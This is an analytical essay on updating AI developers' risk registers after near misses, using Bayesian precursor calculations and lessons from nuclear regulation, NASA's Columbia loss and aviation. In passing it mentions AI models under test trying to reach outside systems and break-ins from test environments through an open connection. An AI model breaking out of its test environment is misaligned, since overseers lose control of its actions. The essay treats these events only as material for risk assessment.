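Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes Anthropic's models and actions as of a coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. A report may include later information, but Anthropic does not guarantee that this information is complete.

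Under the policy, Anthropic will also publish an analysis between risk reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It will do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Both triggers concern new or newly assessed models, and neither explicitly includes incidents or near misses.

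An incident could still reach the next risk report if it revealed a deviation from the safeguards Anthropic has described. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with those safeguards, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. If a report had described test environments as isolated, the open connection behind the four break-ins would have been such a deviation. But under the policy, deviations are generally reported in later risk reports, so the timing would still depend on the reporting schedule.

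In October 2024, Anthropic changed its policy to require evaluations every six months instead of every three, to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It had once finished three days late under the three-month rule, and Anthropic (2026) explains that the delay let its teams improve the methods they used to draw out a model's full capabilities. Avoiding rushed work is a sensible reason to test less often, but more can happen between evaluations when the interval is longer, so there is also a reason to have event triggers.

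OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both well above California's revenue threshold and almost certainly above its computing threshold. State law therefore requires OpenAI to review its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, at least yearly and to publish the reasons for any material change. These reviews cover the rules for assessing risks, so a company could complete one without rescoring any risks. METR (2025) offers developers a template framework, based partly on the EU Code, with separate headings for the events that trigger an assessment, the contents of the assessment and the changelog.

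The table sets out what each rule obliges a developer to do.

| Rule | What sets it off | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, framework assessment | Material doubt about the framework, including from near misses; otherwise the calendar | 12 months at most | Reassess the policy |
| EU Code, Model Report update | Material doubt about a model's safety case, including from near misses; otherwise the calendar | "Reasonable" time after an event; six months for the most capable models | Reassess the model's risks |
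| EU Code, serious incident | Learning that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Report, then assess related risks before closing |
| California and New York, framework review | Calendar | One year | Review the policy |
| California, critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Report only |
| New York, critical safety incident (from 2027) | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | Report only |
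| Anthropic, risk report | Calendar | Three to six months | Reassess risks across models |
| Anthropic, analysis between reports | A significantly more capable or riskier model | At public release, or within 30 days for internal models | Analyse that model's risks |

Only the EU Code both names near misses and requires a new risk assessment when they are serious enough, but it also sets the vaguest deadline for that assessment. In all three places, the firm deadlines are for reporting events to the government, so how quickly a developer files reports is poor evidence of how quickly it updates its risk register.

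### Old entries and stale entries

An entry is stale when it does not reflect relevant evidence that the organisation already holds. Age alone does not make it stale. An entry on flooding at a data centre might go two years without a change because the building, the river and the flood defences are much the same. Chemical plants may go five years before revalidating a hazard study. If the database agent keeps making about one out-of-scope attempt a quarter and reviewers keep stopping 19 in 20, the sample entry's score of 8 is still right, however old it is.

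An entry updated only days ago can already be stale. Suppose the owner updates the sample entry on Monday using last quarter's figures, but another team has known since the previous week that reviewers stopped only three in four test requests. The entry's assumption is outdated even though its date is new.

Four measures help to tell these cases apart.

**Event-to-entry lag** is the time from when an organisation learns of an event to when it records a disposition. New York's "reasonable belief" is a good starting point, because if the count began only once the event was classified, slow classification would shorten the measured lag. The calculation should include events that are still open. If a company settles ten events in five days each and leaves eight others undecided for 90 days, the average for settled events is five days, but the average age across all 18 is (10 × 5 + 8 × 90) ÷ 18,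 or about 43 days. A company should separately record any delay between an event and its discovery, since the lag excludes it.

**The share of qualifying events without a disposition** measures how much evidence nobody has dealt with. If eight of 18 events are undecided, the share is 44 per cent. A few new events will always be waiting, so it is more useful to count only those past their deadline. A company can improve its result by narrowing the definition of "qualifying", so it needs to keep the definition fixed between reviews or recalculate the old figures when the definition changes.

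**Time since the last substantive change** runs from the last time somebody altered an entry's hazard, score, confidence, assumptions or controls. Correcting spelling or naming a new owner does not count. Counting every version of a published framework would treat minor and substantive updates as equal. For example, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, or one about every 34 days after the first. According to Anthropic, neither of the two clarifications in the April version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, while the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

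**A high share of reviews that change only the date** may mean that reviewing has become a formality. A date-only review is sound if the owner checked the evidence, found it in line with the forecast and recorded that. It is most suspicious when relevant events were awaiting review and the record mentions none of them.

The three invented entries below show how the measures work together.

| Entry | Last substantive change | Relevant events since then | Events with a disposition | Date-only reviews | Status |
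|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood at a data centre | 24 months ago | 1 | 1 | 3, each listing the evidence | Current |
| Agent deletes customer data | 3 weeks ago | 3 | 1 | 0 | Probably stale |
| Model under test reaches outside systems | 8 months ago | 4 | 0 | 1, listing nothing | Stale |

The first entry is the oldest and the only one in good order. The second is only "probably" stale because nobody has yet checked whether its two undecided events fit the existing forecast.

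Each measure is easy to improve without improving the register. Staff can shorten the lag by marking every event "no change" as soon as it arrives, and an owner can avoid having a review counted as date-only by rewording a sentence. An organisation that sets a target for one measure should therefore watch the others, and read a sample of the "no change" decisions to check that the reasons make sense.

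Outsiders can calculate almost none of this, because they seldom know how many events a developer was considering or when it decided on each. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the transparency of the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A developer could publish its median lag and its number of overdue events without describing any event in detail, which would avoid most of the security objections to publishing the register.

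### How long events wait for a six-monthly review

Suppose three qualifying events a month affect a developer's register, and the developer reviews them only every six months. At each review, 3 × 6 = 18 events are waiting. If they arrived evenly, the oldest has waited almost six months and the newest hardly at all, so the mean wait is three months. Between reviews, an average of nine events are waiting.

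In general, with λ events a month and T months between reviews, λT events are waiting at each review and the mean wait is T/2 months. Reviewing every three months would halve both figures, to nine events and a month and a half. The developer would make the same number of decisions but hold twice as many meetings, and might do some of the work in a hurry, as Anthropic found with its evaluations.

The mean wait understates the safety benefit of adding a trigger for the worst events. Suppose three of the 18 events meet the trigger and get a decision after half a month, while the other 15 still wait three months for the review. The mean wait falls only from three months to (3 × 0.5 + 15 × 3) ÷ 18, or about 2.6 months, although the most serious events now wait just half a month. A company should therefore report its event-to-entry lag separately for each level of potential severity.

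Publication adds a delay. Suppose a developer publishes a report every six months, each with a coverage date a month earlier, the longest intervals Anthropic's policy allows. An event just before a coverage date can appear in a report a month later, but one the day after that date may not appear for seven months. The mean delay is four months, made up of an average of three months until the next coverage date and one month until publication. With reports every three months, the mean is two and a half months and the longest delay is four. These delays apply to what readers can see. Anthropic may change its internal assessment on the day it learns of an event, and its policy doesn't prevent it from publishing sooner.

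Six months is a long time compared with the pace of Anthropic's releases in 2026. The company published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, published a score for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* covers a release on 1 September, and Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* covers another on 22 September. These four dates span 105 days, so all of them could fall between two six-monthly reviews.

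New models are assessed at release, through system cards and sometimes through the extra analyses described in Anthropic's policy. The reporting schedule matters more for a model already in use. If that model causes a near miss a week after a report's coverage date, the policy does not require Anthropic to publish a reassessment in response, and the company may have released two or three successors by the next risk report. The risk entry would still need a decision, because a successor may share the behaviour or rely on the same control. The entry's owner could easily assume that the new model's assessment had already dealt with the old model's near miss.

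## How a near miss should change a risk score, and why it often does not

An owner who reopens a register entry to meet a deadline still has to decide how much to change the score. This is hard after a near miss because no harm occurred. One colleague may take that as evidence that the controls work, while another may think the company came close to disaster. Both are partly right, and a short calculation can show how much weight to give each view.

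### Updating the two parts of a risk

A developer cannot estimate the rate of a catastrophe by counting catastrophes if there have never been any. It can, however, count precursors, which are events that could start a catastrophe, and estimate the chance that one of them escalates. The risk is the product of the two:

risk per run = rate of precursors per run × chance that a precursor escalates

Suppose a developer's risk register has an entry for a model attacking an outside organisation during testing. A precursor is any test run in which the model tries to reach a real system outside the test. Most attempts do no harm, but one might escalate into a catastrophe by disabling something vital, such as a hospital's network. The developer expects one precursor in 100,000 runs and gives each a 1 per cent chance of escalating. The estimated risk is therefore one catastrophe in 10 million runs,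 or 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per run.

The developer also has to record how confident it is in each estimate. For the rate, it can use a gamma distribution with parameters a and b and mean a/b. The estimate then carries about as much weight as having seen a events in b runs. This developer has little evidence, so it sets a = 0.5 and b = 50,000.

Suppose k precursors then occur in t new runs. If they occur independently and at a constant rate, k follows a Poisson distribution, and the new mean rate is

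(a + k) / (b + t)

The gamma density is proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), where λ is the rate, and the Poisson probability of k events in time t is proportional to λ^k · e^(−tλ). Their product is proportional to λ^(a+k−1) · e^(−(b+t)λ), which is the form of a gamma density with a + k in place of a and b + t in place of b.

A beta distribution serves the same purpose for the chance of escalation. It has parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). If m of the k precursors escalate, the new mean is (α + m)/(α + β + k). The developer represents its 1 per cent estimate as Beta(1, 99), which gives the estimate about as much weight as observing 100 precursors, one of which escalated.

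Suppose the developer finds three precursors in 150,000 runs, none of which escalated. The estimated rate rises to 3.5/200,000, or 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ per run, and the estimated chance of escalation falls to 1/103, or 0.97 per cent. If the two estimates are independent, multiplying their means gives a risk of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per run.

The reassured colleague is right that three harmless outcomes are good news, but they lower the estimated chance of escalation by only 3 per cent. The worried colleague has noticed that precursors are more common than the developer thought, which raises the estimated rate of precursors by 75 per cent.

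The new data also narrow the developer's uncertainty. Before the tests, the middle 90 per cent of the gamma distribution spanned about 0.004 to 3.8 precursors per 100,000 runs. Afterwards it spans about 0.5 to 3.5. The bottom of the range has risen more than a hundredfold while the top has hardly moved, because the three events mostly rule out a rate close to zero.

These calculations assume that the developer found every precursor. If it detects only half of them, 150,000 runs provide as much evidence as 75,000 fully monitored ones, so t should be 75,000. The rate then becomes 3.5/125,000 and the risk about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. If the developer had read a random tenth of its transcripts and still found three precursors, the risk would be about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷. The quality of monitoring can therefore affect the estimate more than one or two extra events.

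| Result of 150,000 runs | Precursors per 100,000 runs | Chance of escalation | Catastrophes per 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the runs | 1.0 | 1.00% | 1.0 |
| No precursors | 0.25 | 1.00% | 0.25 |
| One precursor | 0.75 | 0.99% | 0.74 |
| Three precursors | 1.75 | 0.97% | 1.7 |
| Three precursors, half detected | 2.8 | 0.97% | 2.7 |
| 25 precursors | 12.75 | 0.80% | 10.2 |

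### Why the label may not change

Suppose the register uses labels, and "low" covers risks from 1 × 10⁻⁷ up to 1 × 10⁻⁶ per run. The risk stays "low" after the three near misses, even if the developer missed half of all precursors. If the developer detected every precursor, the risk would reach the next label only after 25 precursors in 150,000 runs, with none escalating.

This entry started at the very bottom of its band. If an estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, in a band that spans a factor of ten, a rise by a factor of 1.7 will move it into the next band only about 23 per cent of the time. An unchanged label therefore doesn't prove that nobody updated the entry. A published change, such as Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low", is more informative, but the underlying estimate could have moved a long way or only just crossed a boundary.

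Even a catastrophe might not change the label. If one of the three precursors had escalated, the estimate would have risen to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is still "low". This result is hard to accept, and it arises because the developer was too confident in its 1 per cent figure, giving it the weight of 100 past precursors. With a weight of ten, the same catastrophe would have raised the estimate to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and changed the label. A register should therefore record how confident the owner is in an estimate, because otherwise nobody can check whether the response to an event was reasonable.

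### When a near miss should lower a score

A score should fall when near misses are rarer than forecast. The developer in the example expected 1.5 precursors in 150,000 runs. If it finds only one, the estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.74 catastrophes per 10 million runs. The many uneventful runs lower the estimate, and the near miss keeps it from falling further.

A near miss can also lower the risk estimate by itself, if it tests a control with little track record. Suppose a developer has logged 40 attempts in a million runs and has just installed a new network block. It guesses that the block will fail one time in ten, but gives this guess only as much weight as ten trials. If every failure leads to harm, the estimated risk of harm is 4.0 per million runs. The block then stops the next attempt. The attempt rate rises slightly, to 41 in a million, but the estimated chance of failure falls from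 1/10 to 1/11, so the estimated risk drops to about 3.7 per million. In general, a stopped attempt lowers the estimate when the developer knows more about how often attempts happen than about how well the control works.

This reasoning assumes that the control stopped the attempt. A single escalation figure does not separate control from luck, so it helps to split the figure in two. In the original example, suppose the 1 per cent is the product of a 10 per cent chance that the network block fails and a 10 per cent chance that harm follows if it does, each with the weight of ten trials. The same three near misses then lead to quite different results.

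| What stopped the three attempts | Chance that the block fails | Chance of harm if it fails | Catastrophes per 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block, all three times | 7.7% | 10.0% | 1.3 |
| The block twice, luck once | 15.4% | 9.1% | 2.4 |
| Luck, all three times | 30.8% | 7.7% | 4.1 |

Nobody was hurt in any of these cases, yet the last estimate is about three times the first.

### How the US nuclear regulator scores near misses

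The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made calculations of this kind for decades. In 1978 a review group recommended that the NRC analyse potentially significant precursors as they appeared. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

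The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines two measures of how close a nuclear plant came to catastrophe, in this case damage to the reactor's core. When an event such as a loss of outside power disturbs the plant, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have led to core damage, given what happened and the further failures that might have followed. When safety equipment was broken but was not needed, they calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted.

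An equipment fault counts as a precursor if it adds at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. For a disturbance, the threshold is the higher of 10⁻⁶ and the plant's own figure for a lasting loss of its normal cooling. The NRC calls an event a "significant precursor" if it reaches 10⁻³, and includes it in reports to Congress.

On 24 July 2024, Unit 1 of the South Texas Project lost outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) estimates the event's conditional core damage probability at 4 × 10⁻⁶, or about a one in 250,000 chance of core damage once the power had failed.

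Four months earlier, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant had scored slightly higher, at 6 × 10⁻⁶, but did not count as a precursor because Waterford's own threshold is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The worst event of this century on the NRC's list was at Davis-Besse in 2002, where inspectors found a leak and corrosion damage in the reactor vessel's head, along with possible faults in emergency cooling. The NRC put the increase in core damage probability at 6 × 10⁻³, about 1,500 times the South Texas figure.

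Most reports never reach a detailed analysis. Plants filed 165 in 2024, and a first screening removed 141. Analysts studied the other 24 and judged nine to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding that no plant had reported. For each detailed analysis, analysts adjust a computer model of the plant to match the event, allow for repairs the crew might have made, and record their assumptions and main uncertainties. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to review any precursor.

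The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 63,005 events and conditions that went through the accident sequence precursor process between 1969 and 2005. Only 262 of them, or 0.42 per cent, had a risk above one in a million.

Some parts of this programme would suit an AI developer's risk register. The NRC publishes a short explanation for each event it analysed and rejected, which amounts to a public record of "no change" decisions. It looks for faults that overlapped in time, since a failed generator is more serious if the spare was under repair that week. It also includes events for which nobody was at fault. The NRC also uses its analyses to update the plant models, for example when an event reveals that two parts can fail from the same cause. A formula that only counts events cannot do this, because it assumes that analysts already know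 every way an accident can happen.

The NRC adds up the probabilities of precursors as well as counting them. It recorded 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. A count alone would have weighted all 74 equally. Adding probabilities also works in the AI example. Three precursors, each with a 1 per cent chance of escalation, make 0.03 expected catastrophes in 150,000 runs, or 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ per run, which is close to the 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ from the full update.

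The programme has weaknesses. Analysts do not redo a finished analysis when a later report reveals an overlapping fault, although they consider the overlap when they assess the later event. The programme also reports some results as coarse labels instead of numbers. When it adopts the result of an NRC inspection, the official result is a colour: white for 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, yellow for 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and red for anything higher. Seven of the ten precursors in 2024 appear only as "White Finding", so a reader cannot tell whether one was nine times as serious as another.

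AI developers would struggle most with the calculation. Nuclear engineers have a model of each plant and long records of how often pumps and generators fail. Developers have no comparable model of how an AI system's unauthorised action could lead to a catastrophe, so their estimate of how likely it is to escalate would be largely a judgement. They can still write that judgement down before an event occurs, so that they don't choose it to fit the score they want.

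### Why people find near misses reassuring

Psychologists have found that people's sense of risk often falls after a near miss, when it should rise. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations and managers fail to learn from near misses because they evaluate them as successes and then feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this felt risk from the risk calculated from statistics.

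In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups of participants data about past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option. Both groups had the failure data, so not knowing the failure statistics cannot explain the difference.

Feeling slightly safer after a near miss can be rational. If someone already knows how often failures occur, one that did no harm is modest evidence that failures are survivable, as with the new network block. The mistake is to give that evidence too much weight and to overlook what the near miss shows about how often things go wrong.

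*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using scenarios that include a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to its abstract, people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger of later hazards and make riskier decisions (reproduced in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

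Researchers call this reading "resilient" because people credit the good outcome to their own protection. In a "vulnerable" reading, people see that only luck saved them. According to an article from AIHA, a US association of occupational health specialists, these are mostly ways of seeing an event rather than kinds of event. The article says research shows unequivocally that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

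Expertise may do little to stop a near miss from making people less cautious. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied how people prepare for storms and floods. According to a Newswise release, both professional risk experts and members of the public took less protective action if they had experienced a near miss.

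Personality also affects how people interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-question scale built from the answers of 298 people recruited online, and reports that a person's general tendency to see near misses as signs of resilience or vulnerability predicted their response to a disaster scenario. Two owners could therefore score the same event differently without either being careless. According to an article on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, researchers have yet to study which interpretation prevails when people with different experiences make a decision together, as a risk committee does.

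Many of these findings come from hypothetical choices by individuals, and airline data test more directly how organisations learn. But the mistake is easy to recognise in AI development. Anthropic was at first optimistic about the research model that stopped its own attack, reading the event as a sign of resilience, but later reruns support reading it as a sign of vulnerability. A risk owner can make this mistake less likely by writing down, before choosing a score, what stopped the event and how often it would stop the same event again.

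### How NASA came to accept foam strikes

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. NASA had known about falling foam for more than 20 years and kept formal hazard records on it.

The space shuttle's original design rules did not allow its fuel tank to shed dangerous debris. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known this would happen. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that with each successful landing, NASA's engineers and managers increasingly regarded the tank's shedding of foam as inevitable, and as either unlikely to threaten safety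 or an acceptable risk.

The largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand near where the tank joined the shuttle. The table shows how NASA treated foam and other debris over the years.

| Flight | Event | NASA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | First known loss of bipod foam | An anomaly, closed after repairs to the tiles |
| STS-27R, December 1988 | Debris from a booster makes 707 dents and knocks off a tile | An anomaly, closed after a change of booster material |
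| STS-50, June 1992 | Bipod foam comes off; inspectors find the largest area of tile damage to date | "Accepted flight risk" for one office, not a safety issue for another |
| STS-56, April 1993 | Damage to a large area of tiles | "In-family", meaning within past experience |
| STS-112, October 2002 | Bipod foam hits a booster | No anomaly, only an "action" to find the cause |

On STS-27R, the missing tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate. The mission's commander later said that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. This was a near miss by luck. The team that investigated it recommended design work to eliminate sources of debris or limit the damage. NASA closed the case because it was switching to a better material for the part of the booster that had shed the debris. The new material dealt with one source of debris but left the tiles as vulnerable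 as before.

When NASA classified an event as an in-flight anomaly, it had to resolve the problem, or show that it did not threaten safety, before the next launch. Imaging specialists recommended that classification for the foam loss on STS-112, and NASA had given it to every earlier loss of bipod foam it knew of. Managers instead assigned an "action" due on 5 December 2002, after the next launch date, and the deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return. Because the foam loss was not formally an anomaly, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's readiness review, and the review documents do not mention it.

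Managers did discuss the foam on 31 October, before the flight in between. They justified flying partly by noting that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, three of which had known losses from the bipod ramp. This is weak evidence of safety, because even if each bipod loss had a one-in-four chance of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through three safely would be 0.75³, or about 42 per cent.

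NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 per cent probability that the same area would not shed foam on the next flight. The Board called this "a sleight-of-hand effort", because the calculation covered only the flights since the previous known loss and included the right-hand ramp, where no one had ever seen foam come off. The Board counted seven losses in the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, or about 10 per cent. Without the fatal flight, the count was six in 71, or 8.5 per cent. NASA missed two of those six at the time, so it had the same detection problem as the developer in the invented example.

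NASA's equivalent of a register entry was Integrated Hazard Report 37, which described falling debris as an accepted risk. Under NASA's definition, the cause of an accepted risk had to be unlikely to recur, but this one had recurred on about one flight in ten. Nobody updated the report after STS-112. The Board found that NASA had a process for revising a hazard analysis when a design changed, but no similar trigger for revising it when an anomaly occurred. The Board thought an update would have forced engineers to consider why the foam came off and what it could do to the tiles.

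The Board was writing with hindsight. Complacency was also not the only cause. A delay would have threatened NASA's schedule for building the space station, and the Board believed this influenced the decision on STS-112. Complacency and schedule pressure are difficult to separate, because a manager under pressure to launch has an incentive to prefer the reassuring interpretation. An AI developer with a release date has a similar incentive.

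### Overreacting to vivid events

A dramatic event can also push a risk score up further than the evidence supports. Some evidence for this comes from how people respond to hurricanes. According to an article on PreventionWeb, a study of about 1 million Florida insurance policies between 2002 and 2008 found that the larger a homeowner's catastrophic loss, the lower the deductible (the part of a loss that the owner pays) they chose at renewal. These homeowners were buying more protection just after a disaster. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite a study of Pitt County, North Carolina, where house prices fell by about 8.3 per cent after Hurricane Floyd.

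Neither result proves that people overreacted, since a buyer can learn something true about a neighbourhood from a flood. The insurance study concerns actual losses, whereas the experiments on complacency concern near misses, so the findings are compatible. Together they suggest that an organisation will tend to do too little after a near miss and too much after a disaster.

The updating formula helps limit overreaction to vivid events by counting each event only once. In the invented example, a single precursor in 150,000 runs should leave the estimate lower than before, even if it was frightening to watch. But if an event reveals a new route to catastrophe, the owner should revise the description of the risk, and perhaps open a new entry, instead of simply raising the old score.

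A public incident also leads companies to search harder, which raises the count of precursors even if the risk has not changed. Suppose the developer reviews its 150,000 runs again more thoroughly and finds three more precursors, for a total of six. The estimated risk is then about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. If the developer had allowed for missing half of the precursors, its earlier estimate would have been 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, and it would barely need to change the score. If it had assumed it had found them all, its estimate would nearly double from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, and it could easily mistake better monitoring for a more dangerous model.

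## How aviation connects near misses to hazard records

US airlines have a rule that makes an anomaly reopen a hazard analysis, which NASA did not have. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, issued a rule in 2015 that requires every large airline to operate a safety management system. FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* describes this as a process-oriented approach to managing safety across a whole organisation. In practice, the airline repeatedly collects evidence, identifies hazards, assesses the risk, introduces a control, and monitors whether the control works.

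### From a report to a new risk assessment

The rule is Part 5 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015) gives its current text. Suppose an airliner is coming in to land when its collision-avoidance system signals the crew to climb because a helicopter is too close, and nobody is hurt. The airline might learn about this from the captain or the aircraft's recorders.

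For this first step, section 5.71 requires the airline to monitor its operations, investigate incidents and run a confidential system in which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal. The airline must also analyse what it collects. Section 5.73 then requires it to assess whether its risk controls are effective and whether new hazards have appeared.

The assessment connects to the hazard record when it finds an ineffective control or a new hazard. Section 5.73(b) then requires the airline to return to risk management, and section 5.51(d) lists the same findings among the occasions for doing so. The airline must analyse the system involved, assess the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If the airline needs a new control, such as a different approach path, it must judge whether the risk will be acceptable with that control before introducing it. The airline then monitors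 the new control too, and section 5.75 requires it to correct any deficiencies its assessments find.

These provisions in effect trigger an update based on what an event reveals about a control or a hazard, whether or not anyone was hurt, so a near miss can trigger one as easily as an accident can. But Part 5 sets no deadline for the new assessment and no numerical test of when a control is ineffective. An airline that dismisses the helicopter as a one-off also won't get as far as assessing the risk.

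Section 5.97 requires the airline to keep the results of risk management for as long as the control remains relevant, and the results of monitoring for at least five years. An auditor could therefore pick the helicopter event from the monitoring records and look for the risk assessment that should have followed. However, the rule does not explicitly require a cross-reference between the two sets of records, or a written reason when an event leads to no change.

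Section 5.57 of Part 5 also requires an airline that identifies a hazard to notify any other organisation that contributes to the safety of its services and could reduce the risk. Organisations covered by Part 5 must investigate the hazard notices they receive.

The US rule follows a model from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) lists the model's four components as safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. ICAO's safety management standards are in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Annex 19 also requires each state to have its own safety programme, set up mandatory and voluntary reporting systems and, with some exceptions, protect safety data from uses such as disciplining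 the people who supplied it.

### Why NASA collects reports of other people's mistakes

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude may be the only person who knows why, and has an obvious reason to keep quiet. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA and NASA established in 1976, gives pilots an incentive to report such errors. It accepts voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

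People who submit ASRS reports get confidentiality and some legal protection. Federal regulations prohibit the FAA from using the reports in enforcement actions, except for information about accidents or crimes. Under a long-standing FAA policy, someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way.

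The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents. According to its *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), experts screen each report for hazards and alert the organisations concerned if they find a critical one. Analysts then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details and code the record by type. This lets anyone search the public database for, say, all the near midair collisions at one airport.

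NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because it does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting in nine US industries and call ASRS the gold standard for a voluntary system managed by a non-regulator. They argue that learning from events and holding people accountable for them often require opposite designs, since people are less likely to report events if they could be fined. A regulator may also prefer not to ask for reports that would reflect badly on its own work.

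This independence means NASA can warn an airline about a hazard but cannot order the airline to reassess it. Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how often something happens, because the number of reports depends on how many people choose to write in.

### Which near misses airlines learned from

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested whether US airlines became safer after near misses. It applied a fixed-effects Poisson regression to accident and incident data from 1990 to 2007. This model for counts of rare events compares each airline with itself over time, so permanent differences between airlines do not distort the result.

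Airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger, which fits the laboratory evidence that people find a harmless outcome reassuring.

The study is observational, and some of the improvement after accidents could be a return to normal after an unusually bad period. That would not easily explain why only one kind of near miss preceded an improvement. The data also end eight years before the FAA's rule on safety management systems, so they describe airlines that mostly had no legal duty to connect near misses to hazard records.

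### The close encounters near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river's east bank that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. The route's maximum height was 200 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter above the shoreline would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent, and closer if it flew further out over the river.

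The NTSB found evidence of this risk in many sources. The table shows how many close calls or close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport each one contained.

| Source | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
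| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

The figure of 15,214 overstates the danger. It amounts to 1.6 per cent of commercial operations at the airport, and the radar data do not show when pilots could see each other and were keeping apart as planned. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are more worrying. None ended in a collision, but that record is statistically compatible with a collision risk of up to about 3.5 per cent per encounter, or roughly one collision every 13 months. The airport's longer history suggests that the real risk was much lower, but 39 months without a collision could not show that it was negligible.

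The FAA monitored collision risk with indicators that could not reveal this hazard. One was the rate at which collision-avoidance systems ordered pilots to climb or descend. Reagan ranked 114th of 257 airports, with 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights compared with a national average of 21.7. But these systems suppress their orders when an aircraft descends below 900 feet, so the rate did not include conflicts at the height where Route 4 crossed the approach. The FAA's analyses also combined all traffic at each airport, which hid the effect of helicopters.

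An automated FAA tool flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff in the Air Traffic Organization, the part of the FAA that runs air traffic control, reviewed the flags and classified none as a near midair collision. The NTSB criticises these reviews as subjective and largely concerned with whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so two reviewers could classify the same one differently.

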